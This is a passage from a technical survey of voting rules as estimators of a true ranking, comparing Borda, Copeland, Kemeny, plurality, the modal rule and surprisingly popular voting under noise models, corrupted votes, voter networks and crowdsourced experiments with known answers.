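The proportions in the eleven-vote profile can also serve as probabilities for an unlimited number of voters. Each vote is then abc with probability 4/11, bac with probability 2/11, bca with probability 3/11 and cab with probability 2/11. As the number of votes grows, Copeland and Kemeny converge to abc, while Borda, plurality and veto converge to bac.

If the true order is abc, Borda is wrong in the long run. It puts b above a about 92% of the time with 110 votes and almost always with 1,100. If the true order is bac, the majority rules are wrong instead. A majority puts a above b about 81% of the time with 110 votes and 99.9% of the time with 1,100. The votes look the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them which family to trust.

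Neither case contradicts the theorems, because votes don't become less likely as they get further from the true ranking under any of the safe distances. If the true ranking is abc, voters never submit acb, one swap away, but 27% of them submit bca, two swaps away. If the true ranking is bac, voters submit abc twice as often as bac.

### Returning the most frequent vote

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *Modal Ranking*, study a rule that is accurate in the limit for every distance. It returns whichever complete ranking the most voters submitted. The true order is the only ranking at distance 0 from itself, so it is the most probable vote, and with enough votes it becomes the most frequent one. The rule also never returns a cycle, because it always returns a ranking that some voter submitted. Dietrich and List call the same idea the global plurality rule.

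No majority-consistent or position-consistent rule is this robust. Suppose the true order is abc, and voters submit abc with probability 40%, bac with 30% and bca with 30%. Most voters put b above a, and b also leads in both position counts, so both families return bac. This noise fits a distance in which bac and bca are each 1 from abc and every other pair of different rankings is 2 apart. The distance satisfies the triangle inequality because any detour through a third ranking is at least 2 long. It is contrived, but votes like these could plausibly arise if many voters overrated b and the correct order were still the most common single answer.

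Caragiannis and colleagues also compare the modal rule with the much larger class of generalized scoring rules. In these rules, each vote adds fixed amounts to a list of totals, and the output depends only on the order of the totals. Nearly all familiar rules belong to this class. Among the rules in it without "holes", the modal rule is the only one that is accurate in the limit for every distance, apart from how it breaks ties. A rule has a hole if it gives one answer for almost all vote shares around some point but a different answer at the point itself. The prominent rules have no holes.

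The modal rule needs a very large number of votes. With ten items and φ = 0.5 under the Mallows model, only about one vote in 300 is completely correct. A normal approximation suggests that the modal rule needs roughly 12,000 votes for a 95% chance of success, while Copeland needs only 123. With 20 items, the modal rule needs more than ten million. With few voters, every ranking is likely to appear at most once, so the rule has no basis for choosing among them.

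### When some votes are corrupt

So far every voter has followed the same noise model. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, start with honest votes drawn from the Mallows model, then let an adversary who sees all the votes replace up to a share ε of them with any others. This covers both careless voters and groups that coordinate.

Corruption can make exact recovery impossible. At φ = 0.5, two thirds of honest voters put a pair of neighbours in the right order. By replacing one vote in six, the adversary can reduce this to one half and make the votes look the same whichever of the two items is truly higher. In general, the share needed is

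(1 − φ) / (2(1 + φ)),

which falls to 2.6% at φ = 0.9. No rule can reliably recover the whole order once the adversary controls this share. Below it, the majority is still right about every pair when there are enough votes, so Copeland and Kemeny tolerate as much corruption as any rule can.

Borda tolerates less corruption when there are many items. With 20 items and φ = 0.5, an honest vote gives an item in the middle of the order about 1 point more, on average, than the item just below it. A corrupt vote that puts the lower item first and the higher one last takes away 19 points, which cancels about 19 honest votes, so corrupting 5% of the votes is enough to reverse the pair. With 100 items, it takes about 1%. Liu and Moitra warn that a single outlying vote can usually badly damage a maximum likelihood estimator. With fairly accurate voters, this warning applies more to Borda than to Kemeny,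 because Kemeny depends only on the majority margins, and changing one ballot moves each margin by at most 2 votes.

Their own method is for heavy noise, where 1 − φ may be smaller than ε. Exact recovery is then out of reach, so they aim for an answer close to the truth. Their measure of error squares the number of places by which each item is off, adds these up and takes the square root. They prove that their method keeps this error below a constant times

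ε × ln(1/ε) / (1 − φ),

provided that ε is below 10% and the number of votes grows a little faster than (m/ε)². The method works with positions, as Borda does, but filters out the influence of corrupt votes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of items, and no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. Since the constant is unspecified, however, the bound doesn't say how far wrong a particular answer might be.

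### Worst-case errors

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, replace the probabilistic noise model with a single assumption, that the votes are on average at most a distance t from the true ranking. They ask how close to that ranking a voting rule is guaranteed to get.

If the average distance from the votes to the true ranking is at most t, the Kemeny ranking is at most 2t from the true ranking. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest possible average distance to the votes, so its average is also at most t. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the Kemeny ranking and the true ranking is at most the sum of their distances to any one vote. Averaging over the votes gives a bound of at most 2t.

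In general, no rule can guarantee an error below 2t. Suppose half the voters submit one ranking and the other half submit the same ranking with the top two items swapped. If either ranking is the truth, the average error t is ½. A rule has to choose one of them, and if it chooses the wrong one, its error is 1, which is 2t. Adding voters who split in the same way doesn't help. The same limit of 2t holds, up to rounding, for the footrule, maximum displacement and Cayley distances over a wide range of t.

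Kemeny isn't always the safest choice for a particular set of votes. The worst-case optimal rule lists every ranking whose average distance to the votes is at most t, then returns the ranking whose greatest distance from any of these is smallest. In the eleven-vote profile, the average distance is 1.09 for abc, which is Kemeny's ranking, 1.18 for bac, 1.27 for bca and at least 1.73 for the others. If t is 1.1, only abc is possible, so the rule returns it. If t is 1.3, the true ranking could be abc, bac or bca, and the rule returns bac because it is one swap from each of the other two. Borda also returns bac.

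Rules that return a single voter's ranking also have error guarantees. The submitted ranking with the smallest average distance to all the votes is within 3t of the truth, and it is quick to find. The ranking of a randomly chosen voter has an expected error of at most t, which is close to the best possible guarantee for any randomised rule. But this bound holds only on average over the draw, and a single draw can be far off.

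The researchers tested their rule on Mao and colleagues' rankings of dot pictures and sliding-tile puzzles. It came closer to the true order than 11 familiar rules did, including Borda, Copeland and Kemeny. But the researchers calculated t from the true order, which gave their rule information the others lacked. The rule still did better than the others with a moderate overestimate of t, but not always with an underestimate.

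### Voters who influence each other

People who talk to each other make some of the same mistakes. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka model this in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* with a network of voters. Each item has a true quality, and each conversation between two connected voters produces an estimate of every item's quality, with normally distributed errors. A voter averages the estimates from all their conversations, possibly with unequal weights, and ranks the items by the result. Two connected voters share an estimate, so their votes are correlated. The voting rule takes only the votes as input, not the network.

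If the errors are equally large for all items, Copeland, Kemeny, Borda and the modal rule are accurate in the limit for every network, provided that no voter relies too heavily on one conversation. Voters with few connections share errors with only a few others, while those with many connections can share errors with many people but average so many estimates that their votes are almost certainly right.

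Plurality can fail to recover the true order. Suppose all voters are connected to one another except one, who is connected to a single member of the group. In a large group, everyone else averages so many conversations that they all submit the true order, abc. They give no first places to b or c, so the last voter, who has heard only one conversation, decides how those two items are ranked. If this voter puts c first, plurality returns acb.

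The results change when some items are harder to judge than others. In one example, the true qualities of a, b and c are 9, 7 and 3, and the estimates have standard deviations of 17, 2 and 1. One central voter is connected to all the others, who have no other connections, so almost all the votes are independent. Item a beats b on 55% of these ballots and c on 64%, and b beats c on 96%. The majority relation is therefore abc, the true ranking. But b earns 1.42 Borda points per ballot on average and a only 1.18, so Borda converges on bac. As in the eleven-vote profile, b's large win over c puts it ahead of a, but here this happens simply because voters find a much harder to judge than b or c.

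In another example, alternatives a, b and c have qualities of 9, 6 and 5, with standard deviations of 18, 20 and 10, and the modal rule converges on acb instead of the true order, abc. The estimates of b vary so much that b tends to land at one end of a ballot instead of in the middle. The true order is no longer the most probable vote, so the modal rule is no longer guaranteed to find it.

Majority-consistent rules remain accurate in the limit as long as the variance of the errors is bounded. With normal errors, the better item wins a comparison more than half the time, however much the two variances differ. Procaccia and colleagues extend this to other error distributions and to voters who take a weighted median of their estimates instead of an average.

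When voters strongly influence one another, every rule that treats them alike can fail. Suppose each person starts with an opinion, one central voter listens to everyone, and all the others copy the central voter's initial opinion. The others' votes are then identical and contain no more information than one person's first guess. For someone who knows the network, the best rule in this case is a dictatorship that returns the central voter's final ranking, because that ranking combines everyone's opinions.

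### Counting wins in single comparisons

Voters may provide separate comparisons of two items instead of complete rankings. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) studies sorting items by the number of comparisons they win. The paper assumes no noise model connecting the pairs, so the chance that one item beats another can be any number.

They define the correct order by each item's average chance of winning against the other items. Suppose there are m items and r comparisons of every pair. Counting wins then recovers the whole order with high probability if the averages of neighbouring items differ by at least

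8 × √( ln m / (m × r) ).

No method can cope with gaps that are smaller than this by more than a constant factor.

Shah and Wainwright call their method Copeland, but for full rankings it is closer to Borda. It counts every comparison an item wins, not only the contests it wins by majority. It agrees with Copeland if each pair is compared exactly once. If we break the eleven votes into separate comparisons, counting wins gives the Borda scores and the order bac, while Copeland returns abc. Shah and Wainwright note that their method is a special case of the Borda count.

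The guarantee needs no assumptions about noise partly because the correct order is defined as the one that counting wins estimates. In many standard models, this is also the order of the items' underlying qualities. But if the true order in the eleven-vote example is abc, counting wins recovers a different order.

The method is also not the most efficient one for every kind of noise. Suppose voters judge every pair correctly with probability ½ + γ, independently and without redrawing. Two neighbours in the true order then have the same chance of beating any other item, so only their comparisons with each other separate them. By Shah and Wainwright's analysis, the method needs on the order of m³ ln m / γ² comparisons. Taking the majority on each pair needs only about m² ln m / γ², because comparisons with other items no longer add noise.

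### Voters' utility instead of a true order

Borda and Copeland also do well in recent work on a different problem. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, suppose that each voter gets a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each candidate. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the expected total utility of the rule's winner. Voters rank the candidates with random error, and a parameter β ≥ 1 describes how closely the rankings follow their utilities. A voter puts a candidate first with probability proportional to e^(β × utility), then fills each later place in the same way from the candidates who remain.

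With very many voters, Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most

β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

regardless of the number of candidates. For β = 5 and 100 candidates, this is about 5.1. Plurality's distortion is at least about 49, and it is about 100 or more for a random dictatorship, which elects the first choice of a randomly chosen voter. Suppose one candidate brings everyone a tiny benefit and the other 99 bring none. Voters barely notice the difference, so a random voter's first choice is the useful candidate only about 1% of the time.

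These results don't measure how well a rule recovers a hidden true order, because voters can have different utilities without anyone being mistaken, and distortion depends only on the winner. The comparison reverses when the rankings contain no random error. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, plurality's distortion is within a constant factor of the lowest any deterministic rule can achieve, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland has no upper limit.

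## Exact calculation and simulation

With three items and three voters, one can calculate each rule's accuracy exactly instead of bounding it. Each voter can submit any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. Suppose the true order is abc and the votes follow the Mallows model with φ = 0.5. The rankings abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba have weights 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, out of 21. The probability of a profile is the product of its three weights divided by 21³, or 9,261. For example, the probability that the first two voters submit abc and the third submits bca is 8 × 8 × 2 / 9,261, or about 1.4%.

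A rule's chance of exact recovery is the total probability of the profiles on which it returns abc. The same list of profiles also gives the average number of misordered pairs and the chance that the rule ranks the best item first. For all the figures, rules break ties at random.

| Rule | Whole order right | Best item on top | Average wrong pairs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 49.8% | 67.9% | 0.67 |
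| Copeland | 49.6% | 67.9% | 0.67 |
| Borda | 47.5% | 67.1% | 0.68 |
| Plurality | 39.7% | 65.3% | 0.82 |
| Veto | 39.7% | 57.1% | 0.82 |
| Dictator | 38.1% | 57.1% | 0.90 |

### Three first places against one full ranking

The figure for plurality is easy to work out by hand. A voter puts a first with probability 12/21 = 4/7, b first with probability 2/7 and c first with probability 1/7. Plurality can return abc in three cases:

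- Two voters put a first and one puts b first. This has probability 3 × (4/7)² × 2/7 = 96/343, and the output is always abc.
- All three voters put a first, with probability 64/343. Items b and c tie at zero, so the output is abc half the time, which adds 32/343.
- Each item gets one first place, with probability 48/343. All six orders are then equally likely, which adds 8/343.

The total is 136/343, or 39.7%. A single voter's ranking is right 38.1% of the time, so two more voters add less than two percentage points. Plurality ignores the order of the lower two items on every ballot. It puts a above b 71% of the time and b above c only 64% of the time, compared with 67% for a single voter on either pair.

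Plurality does worse relative to a single voter when voters are more accurate. At φ = 0.3, one voter gets the whole order right 55% of the time and plurality with three voters only 53%, because all three voters often rank a first, which leaves b and c tied and their order decided at random.

Veto is as likely as plurality to recover the exact ranking, by symmetry, but it places c last more often than it places a first. With three voters, it places the best item, a, first exactly as often as a dictatorship does.

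Borda loses to Copeland only because of ties. If two of the three voters put x above y, x gains at least one point over y on each of their ballots and loses at most two on the third, so Borda can tie x and y but can't put y above x. On the votes abc, abc and bca, for example, a and b have 4 points each, although the majority relation is abc. Such ties help when the majority relation is wrong, as it is about b and c on the votes acb, acb and bac, but harmful ties are twice as common. If Borda used the majority to break its two-way ties, it would match Copeland's 49.6%.

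How ties are counted can therefore change a comparison. If every tie counts as a failure, Copeland recovers the true order 49.1% of the time, Borda 40.8%, and plurality and veto 28.0%, well below the dictator.

### Ten voters and four items

Ten voters ranking four items can produce 24¹⁰ profiles, about 63 trillion, so researchers usually draw random profiles instead of listing them all. Mao and colleagues drew 100,000 profiles of this size for each noise level they tested, under two kinds of noise.

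The first was Condorcet's noise, in which voters redraw cyclic judgments. Its accuracy p ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, which corresponds to φ falling from about 0.82 to about 0.49. The second was Thurstone noise, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each voter perceives each item's true value plus a random error, then ranks the items by perceived value. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for every item. The researchers spaced the four true values evenly, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 between neighbours.

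Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the gap between neighbouring items is 0.4. The difference between two errors then has a standard deviation of √2, so a voter orders neighbours correctly 61% of the time, items two places apart 71% of the time, and items three places apart 80% of the time. A single voter's comparisons can't form a cycle, because each voter sorts the items by one set of numbers.

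The comparison covered plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a rule that estimates the true values by fitting the Thurstone model to the votes. Maximin scores an item by its worst head-to-head result. In the eleven-vote profile, these scores are 6 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c, so maximin ranks them abc.

Among the simple rules, Borda misordered the fewest pairs at nearly every setting. Kemeny did slightly better under Condorcet's noise with p above 0.6, and also in the three-voter table, where p = 2/3. Plurality picked the wrong top item most often under both kinds of noise, and it and maximin ordered the full list poorly. Maximin has trouble with the lower items because their worst results usually come against the strongest items, and it then ignores how two low items did against each other.

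Under Thurstone noise, Borda was almost exactly as accurate as the rule built for that noise. In the example above, the odds of a correct judgment are about 1.6 to 1 for neighbours, 2.5 to 1 for items two places apart and 4 to 1 for items three places apart. Borda does well because each extra place multiplies the odds by roughly 1.6, which is close to the pattern that makes it the maximum likelihood estimator. Evenly spaced values therefore favour Borda, and the simulations don't show how it would do if, say, two items were nearly equal and the other two far apart.

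### From Kemeny's noise to Borda's

Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, varied how quickly accuracy rises with distance. They had figure skating in mind, where a panel of judges ranks the skaters and the governing body must choose a rule before seeing any votes. In their model, a judge compares two skaters who are k places apart in the true order, and the odds of a correct judgment are

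e^(α + β(k − 1)).

A judge whose judgments form a cycle starts again. With β = 0 the model is the Mallows model, which is ideal for Kemeny, and with β = α it is the noise model ideal for Borda. Values of β between 0 and α give intermediate conditions.

They compared Borda and Kemeny with two rules that the International Skating Union had used. The older one ranks skaters mainly by their median place. The newer one, adopted in 1998, counts how many rivals each skater beats or ties by majority and breaks ties by Borda score. With nine judges, no head-to-head contest can be tied, so the newer rule is Copeland with Borda as the tie-breaker. The main results for nine judges are below. Each rule is scored by its misordered pairs, and a tie counts as half a mistake.

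| Accuracy at 1, 2 and 3 places apart | Items | Rules, from fewest mistakes to most |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 4 to 6 | Copeland with Borda, Kemeny, median, Borda |
| 73%, 79%, 83% | 3 to 8 | Copeland with Borda, Kemeny, median, Borda |
| 75%, 88%, 95% | 3 to 12 | Borda, median, Copeland with Borda, Kemeny |
| 60%, 80%, 92% | 3 to 6 | Borda, median, Copeland with Borda, Kemeny |

Borda goes from last to first as β approaches or passes α. Judges compare neighbouring skaters with the same accuracy in the first and third rows, so the reversal comes entirely from how well they compare skaters who are further apart.

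Kemeny and Copeland with Borda were always close, because both return the majority relation when it has no cycle. The skating rule did slightly better than Kemeny in the first row, where Kemeny is the maximum likelihood rule. This can happen because the most likely order does not always have the fewest expected mistakes.

The number of judges mattered too. With three judges and the accuracies in the third row, Borda was the worst rule for up to five items and the best for eight or more. Much of this is because Borda often ties neighbouring items when there are three judges, as it did in the exact calculation. A tie counts half as much as a reversal if the penalty is the number of wrong pairs, but relatively less if the penalty grows with the square of each item's mistakes. Under the squared penalty, Borda was the best of the four rules for every number of items in this setting.

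The researchers also tested a maximum likelihood rule that was given the true α and β. It was almost always the most accurate, but no real organiser would know these values. It also had to check every possible order, which limited it to seven items. A wrong guess could seriously reduce its accuracy. In the third row, the true β is 0.9. With five items, a version that used 1.5 still beat everything except Borda and the version given the true values, but a version that used 1.75 was worse than all the others.

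This model takes a lot of computation to simulate because cyclic judgments have to be redrawn. With twelve items and the accuracies in the second row, 99.9% of simulated judgments were cyclic, and it took more than 209 million attempts to get 33,000 usable profiles. Real judges presumably don't compare every pair independently and throw away almost all of their attempts, so the model is better understood as a convenient formula for the probability of each ranking.

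### Picking one correct option

The choice of rule matters less when only the best item is needed. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how often several rules pick a single correct option. They started from the probability that a voter puts each option first, and modelled the full ballot as draws from an urn holding balls for each option in proportion to these probabilities. The first ball drawn fills first place, and the voter removes all balls for that option before drawing again. If a, b and c have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the ranking abc has probability 0.4 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.2, and bac has probability 0.3 × 0.4/0.7, or about 0.17.

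In this example, *a* is correct and the other two are equally wrong. The table gives the chance that each method makes *a* the only winner. Pairwise majority means *a* beats both others head to head.

| Voters | Plurality | Pairwise majority | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.9% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| 31 | 58.1% | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| 51 | 66.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| 71 | 72.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% |

List and Goodin conclude that with a reasonably large electorate, all the standard rules are nearly equally good at finding the right answer, so people can choose among them on grounds of fairness or simplicity. This holds well when voters are fairly accurate: if the probabilities are 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24, all three methods are right at least 97% of the time with 51 voters. In the harder example above, though, plurality still trails Borda by nearly ten percentage points at 71 voters, and it needs 51 voters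 to do as well as Borda with 31.

Some of plurality's failures are ties, which the calculation counts as errors. With 11 voters, plurality has no single winner 22.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Borda. With 71 voters, the figures fall to 5.8% and 2.5%, so most of the remaining gap comes from wrong winners.

The result doesn't extend to the full ranking. In the three-voter table, plurality is less than three points behind Kemeny at putting the best item on top, but ten points behind at recovering the full ranking. List and Goodin compared the rules with at most three options because larger cases required too much computing power at the time. They describe the calculations as illustrative.

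### Voters who have seen different amounts

These calculations all assume equally reliable voters. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, simulated voters who have seen different numbers of noisy samples of each item. Each voter ranks the items by their sample averages. The voting rule receives the rankings and the number of samples behind each one, but not the samples themselves. The rule is scored by regret, the difference in true quality between the best item and the one it selects.

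Suppose two items have equally noisy samples and a voter has sampled each one c times. If voters reported their averages, the best weight for each report would be proportional to c. For rankings of the two items, Pitis and Zhang derive a weight proportional to √c, so a voter with four times as many samples should count twice as much. Extra experience adds less weight to a ranking because the ranking doesn't record how far apart the averages were. In the simulations, rules based on these derivations did better than standard rules and than simpler ways of giving experienced voters more weight. To use this method, an organiser would need a reasonable measure of each voter's experience.

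### Changing the noise changes the winner

A recent simulation with many more items also found that the best rule depends on the noise. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* generated 50 elections from the Mallows model with φ = 0.4 and 50 from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each ballot by the same kind of urn draw that List and Goodin used. Each election had 100 voters and 100 items. Each voter ranked ten items, and each item appeared on ten ballots. Kemeny came closest to the true order under Mallows noise, while the maximum likelihood rule for Plackett–Luce came closest under Plackett–Luce noise.

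This design puts plurality and veto at a disadvantage in the comparison. An item on ten ballots can have from 0 to 10 first places, so plurality can sort the 100 items into at most eleven tied groups. Veto has the same limit because it counts only last places.

The next table repeats the exact calculation for three voters under the two noise models that the section on likelihood used for scoring rules. Only the noise model changes, which makes its effect easier to see. Under Borda's noise, the six rankings have weights 16, 8, 8, 2, 2 and 1, out of 37. Under plurality's noise, they have weights 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, out of 12. The table gives the chances of recovering the whole order.

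| Rule | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Borda's noise | Plurality's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 49.8% | 58.4% | 30.9% |
| Copeland | 49.6% | 58.4% | 30.9% |
| Borda | 47.5% | 58.4% | 31.2% |
| Plurality | 39.7% | 49.2% | 34.0% |
| Veto | 39.7% | 49.2% | 24.5% |
| Dictator | 38.1% | 43.2% | 25.0% |

Kemeny, Copeland and Borda perform exactly equally well under Borda's noise. With only three votes, Borda cannot rank two items against the majority's preference, and whenever it ties two items, both orders are equally likely under this noise. Under plurality's noise, plurality is the best rule and veto is worse than dictatorship, because the lower places on a ballot add no information about the true order beyond what the first place gives.

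Simulating more profiles reduces the random error in the estimates for a given noise model, but it does not show which model to use, and that choice largely determines which rule is most accurate. To claim that one rule is more accurate for real voters, researchers therefore need evidence about the mistakes those voters make. They can get it by asking people to rank items whose order is already known.

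## Experiments where the true order is known

Mao and colleagues tested plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and the Thurstone fit on both simulated rankings and rankings by real people. In the simulations, plurality picked the wrong top item most often. With real people's rankings, plurality was never the worst rule for picking the top item, while Borda was consistently among the worst.

### Dots and sliding puzzles

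Some workers ordered the pictures of dots, and others ordered sliding puzzles. A sliding puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Workers ranked four scrambled puzzles by the fewest moves needed to solve them, which the researchers had computed. The puzzles in the easiest sets needed 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves, and those in the hardest sets needed 11, 14, 17 and 20. Consecutive puzzles always differed by three moves, but longer solutions are harder to judge.

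Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings per set, or 3,200 rankings per task. Workers earned 10 cents per ranking and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. The items appeared in random order, so a worker who made no effort would not favour any particular ranking. The researchers then drew random groups of ten voters and applied all five rules to each group.

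All the rules made more mistakes on harder sets, as expected. Borda's disadvantage in picking the top item was statistically significant at several but not all difficulty levels. Over the whole order, plurality and maximin misordered clearly more pairs than Borda, Kemeny and the Thurstone fit, as in the simulations. None of those three was clearly best. The pattern was similar for dots and puzzles, so it is unlikely to be specific to one task.

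Mao and colleagues recommend Borda for ranking a whole list, because it is simple and did as well as the Thurstone fit. For picking one item, they support plurality, which needs only one name from each voter.

### A kind of noise that fits both results

Plurality can be good at finding the top item but bad at ordering the rest when some voters are careful and others are careless. Suppose the true order of four items is abcd, four of ten voters submit that order, and the other six submit random rankings. The results for the two rules, with ties broken at random, are below.

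| Rule | Wrong top item | Average wrong pairs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3.4% | 1.53 |
| Borda | 19% to 23% | 0.65 |

Among the careful voters, item a leads every other item by four first places, and a random ballot can change that lead by at most one. Under Borda, a leads b by only four points, and a random ballot can change that lead by up to three. But the careful voters give no first places to b, c or d, so plurality orders those three items at random and gets half of their three pairs wrong on average. Borda usually orders them correctly, and when it mistakenly puts b first, it gets only one pair wrong.

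The Mallows model makes this kind of carelessness unlikely. At φ = 0.5 with four items, a voter puts the best item first 53% of the time, second 27%, third 13% and last 7%. In the example above, the average voter puts it first 55% of the time and in each of the other places 15%. The two kinds of noise look almost the same if only first places are counted, but the best item comes last more than twice as often in the second. Using the lower places helps Borda when voters' mistakes are small but hurts it when they are large.

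This explanation suits the puzzles better than the dots. Some workers judged the puzzles quickly in their heads, while others used pencil and paper, built a physical puzzle or wrote code to find the shortest solution. Dot workers reported no such differences and often said that they could only judge by eye. Mao and colleagues therefore found the dot results more surprising. The example also wrongly predicts that Kemeny would clearly beat Borda on the whole order, since pairwise majorities would get only about 0.38 of the six pairs wrong.

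The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on Mallows or Thurstone simulations alone to choose a rule for picking one item. The simulations were more reliable when the goal was to recover the whole order, because plurality ignores the lower places on each ballot whatever form voters' errors take.

### Rankings combined with numerical guesses

Asking for more than a ranking can also improve the result. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues (2020) had 300 online workers rank pictures by number of dots and then guess the number in each picture. Each of the four tasks had its own 30 pictures of 50 to 79 dots. A worker saw only two, three, five or six pictures in each task, so the researchers had to combine small overlapping rankings to order all 30.

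Plurality, Borda and Copeland, which used only the rankings, generally did worse than models that search for the answer closest to everyone's responses. The three most accurate models all used the numerical guesses, and two of them also used the rankings. The comparison therefore reflects differences in the information used as well as in the rules.

Averaging the guesses for each picture was one of the worst ways to order the pictures. A worker who always guesses ten dots too many raises the average of whichever pictures that worker sees. The more successful models compared guesses by the same worker, so a constant error of this kind cancels out.

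Results were more accurate when workers ranked more pictures at once. Six pictures are harder to order perfectly than two, but one ranking of six contains 15 pairwise comparisons and links more of the 30 pictures to one another. Kemmer and colleagues expected accuracy to fall eventually as tasks grew, but it had not done so at six pictures.

In *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 600 workers. They turned each worker's guesses into a second ranking, which the voting rules counted as another ballot. Borda was the best of the three voting rules. When workers guessed one picture at a time, the optimisation model beat the voting rules by an average of only 2% of the pairs, or about 9 of 435. With 300 workers who each saw five pictures, Borda misordered about 17 pairs and the optimisation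 model about 19. Borda took less than a second. Some runs of the model took up to ten hours in pilot tests, so the researchers stopped it after ten minutes.

Half of the workers instead typed their guesses under the pictures as they had just arranged them. Their guesses agreed better with their rankings but were less accurate. In the five-picture task, the optimisation model misordered 34% of pairs with 300 of these workers, compared with 16% with 30 workers who guessed one picture at a time. A fresh guess may correct mistakes in the ranking that a guess based on the ranking would repeat.

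Collecting both a ranking and guesses from each worker also gave more accurate results than collecting them from separate workers. In the three-picture task, groups of 100 workers who gave both misordered a median of 14% of pairs. When the rankings came from 100 workers and the guesses from 100 others, the median was 18%.

### When most voters share a mistake

Combining votes works well if voters make different mistakes, because many of those mistakes cancel out. It does not help if most voters share a false belief. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, give the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

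If most voters wrongly rank b above a and their other judgments give no reason to doubt it, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all put b first. The ballots look the same as those well-informed voters would cast if b were better, so choosing between these rules does not solve this problem.

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way around this in 2017. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

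Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes although it is not. An organiser who knew both rates could tell from a 60% vote that the right answer is no. Organisers don't know these rates, but voters' predictions can supply them. In this example, the 60% who believe that Philadelphia is the capital predict that 90% will say yes, and the other 40% predict 60%. The average prediction is

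0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

Only 60% say "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 22%, so the method picks "no".

The version used for rankings makes a slightly different calculation. With two possible answers, it reduces to multiplying each answer's share of the votes by the share that its supporters expect the other answer to get. "Yes" scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and "no" scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. "No" scores higher because its supporters, who know the truth, expect to be outnumbered.

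The method works only if the two groups make different predictions. If everyone correctly predicted a 60% vote for "yes", both answers would score 0.24 and the predictions would not help choose between them. The proof that the method finds the right answer with enough voters also assumes that people who give the correct answer are more confident in it than those who give any other answer. The method would still fail if even the experts shared a misconception.

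### Surprisingly popular rankings

Four items have 24 possible rankings and five have 120, so few people could predict how often each would appear. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues asked people to predict only the most common ranking or the most common top choice, then applied the method to each pair of items separately. The pairwise results can form a cycle, just as pairwise majorities can. The researchers counted how many of these results were wrong without combining them into a ranking.

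The study had 720 online workers and 60 questions. In each question, workers ranked four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. On average, individual votes were about as accurate as random guesses, with the wrong item on top about three times in four and about three of the six pairs in the wrong order. A dictatorship rule would do no better on average, because it adopts a single worker's vote.

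The method did much better when workers gave a full ranking and also predicted the most common one. It beat plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and two elimination rules, even though those rules had three times as many votes. Asking for a top choice and a detailed prediction gave better results than asking for a full ranking and a simple prediction, so if voters will answer only one detailed question, the prediction may be the better choice.

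Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended the method to lists of 36 items in the same three domains. Each of 432 workers saw five items at a time. The researchers compared the method with Borda, Copeland, maximin and Schulze, which ranks items by their strongest chains of majority wins. They measured accuracy by two rank correlations, the share of correctly ordered pairs at each distance in the true order, and how many of the true top items appeared near the top of the output.

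The researchers tested two ways of combining the answers. The more successful one uses predictions to correct the order within each group of five, then merges the corrected orders with an ordinary voting rule. The other merges the votes first and corrects them afterwards. It beat the ordinary rules except Schulze, which matched it. With the first approach, asking voters for an unordered top two and a prediction of the group's top two worked about as well as asking for full rankings.

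The same three researchers released the data in *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026), which contains 12,384 answers from 1,152 people. These totals equal those of the 2021 and 2024 studies combined, so the dataset appears to pool their answers rather than replicate the studies.

The next table shows its results for workers who both gave and predicted a full ranking. Each entry gives the Kendall tau correlation with the true order, first for votes alone and then with predictions added. A correlation of 1 means every pair is in the right order, 0 means half are, and −1 means none are.

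| Order to recover | Borda | Copeland | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items in one question | 0.14, then 0.65 | 0.15, then 0.66 | 0.11, then 0.65 |
| Five items in one question | 0.07, then 0.83 | 0.03, then 0.85 | 0.04, then 0.83 |
| Whole list of 50 | 0.08, then 0.40 | 0.13, then 0.54 | 0.40, then 0.62 |
| Whole list of 36 | 0.03, then 0.67 | 0.09, then 0.81 | 0.40, then 0.86 |

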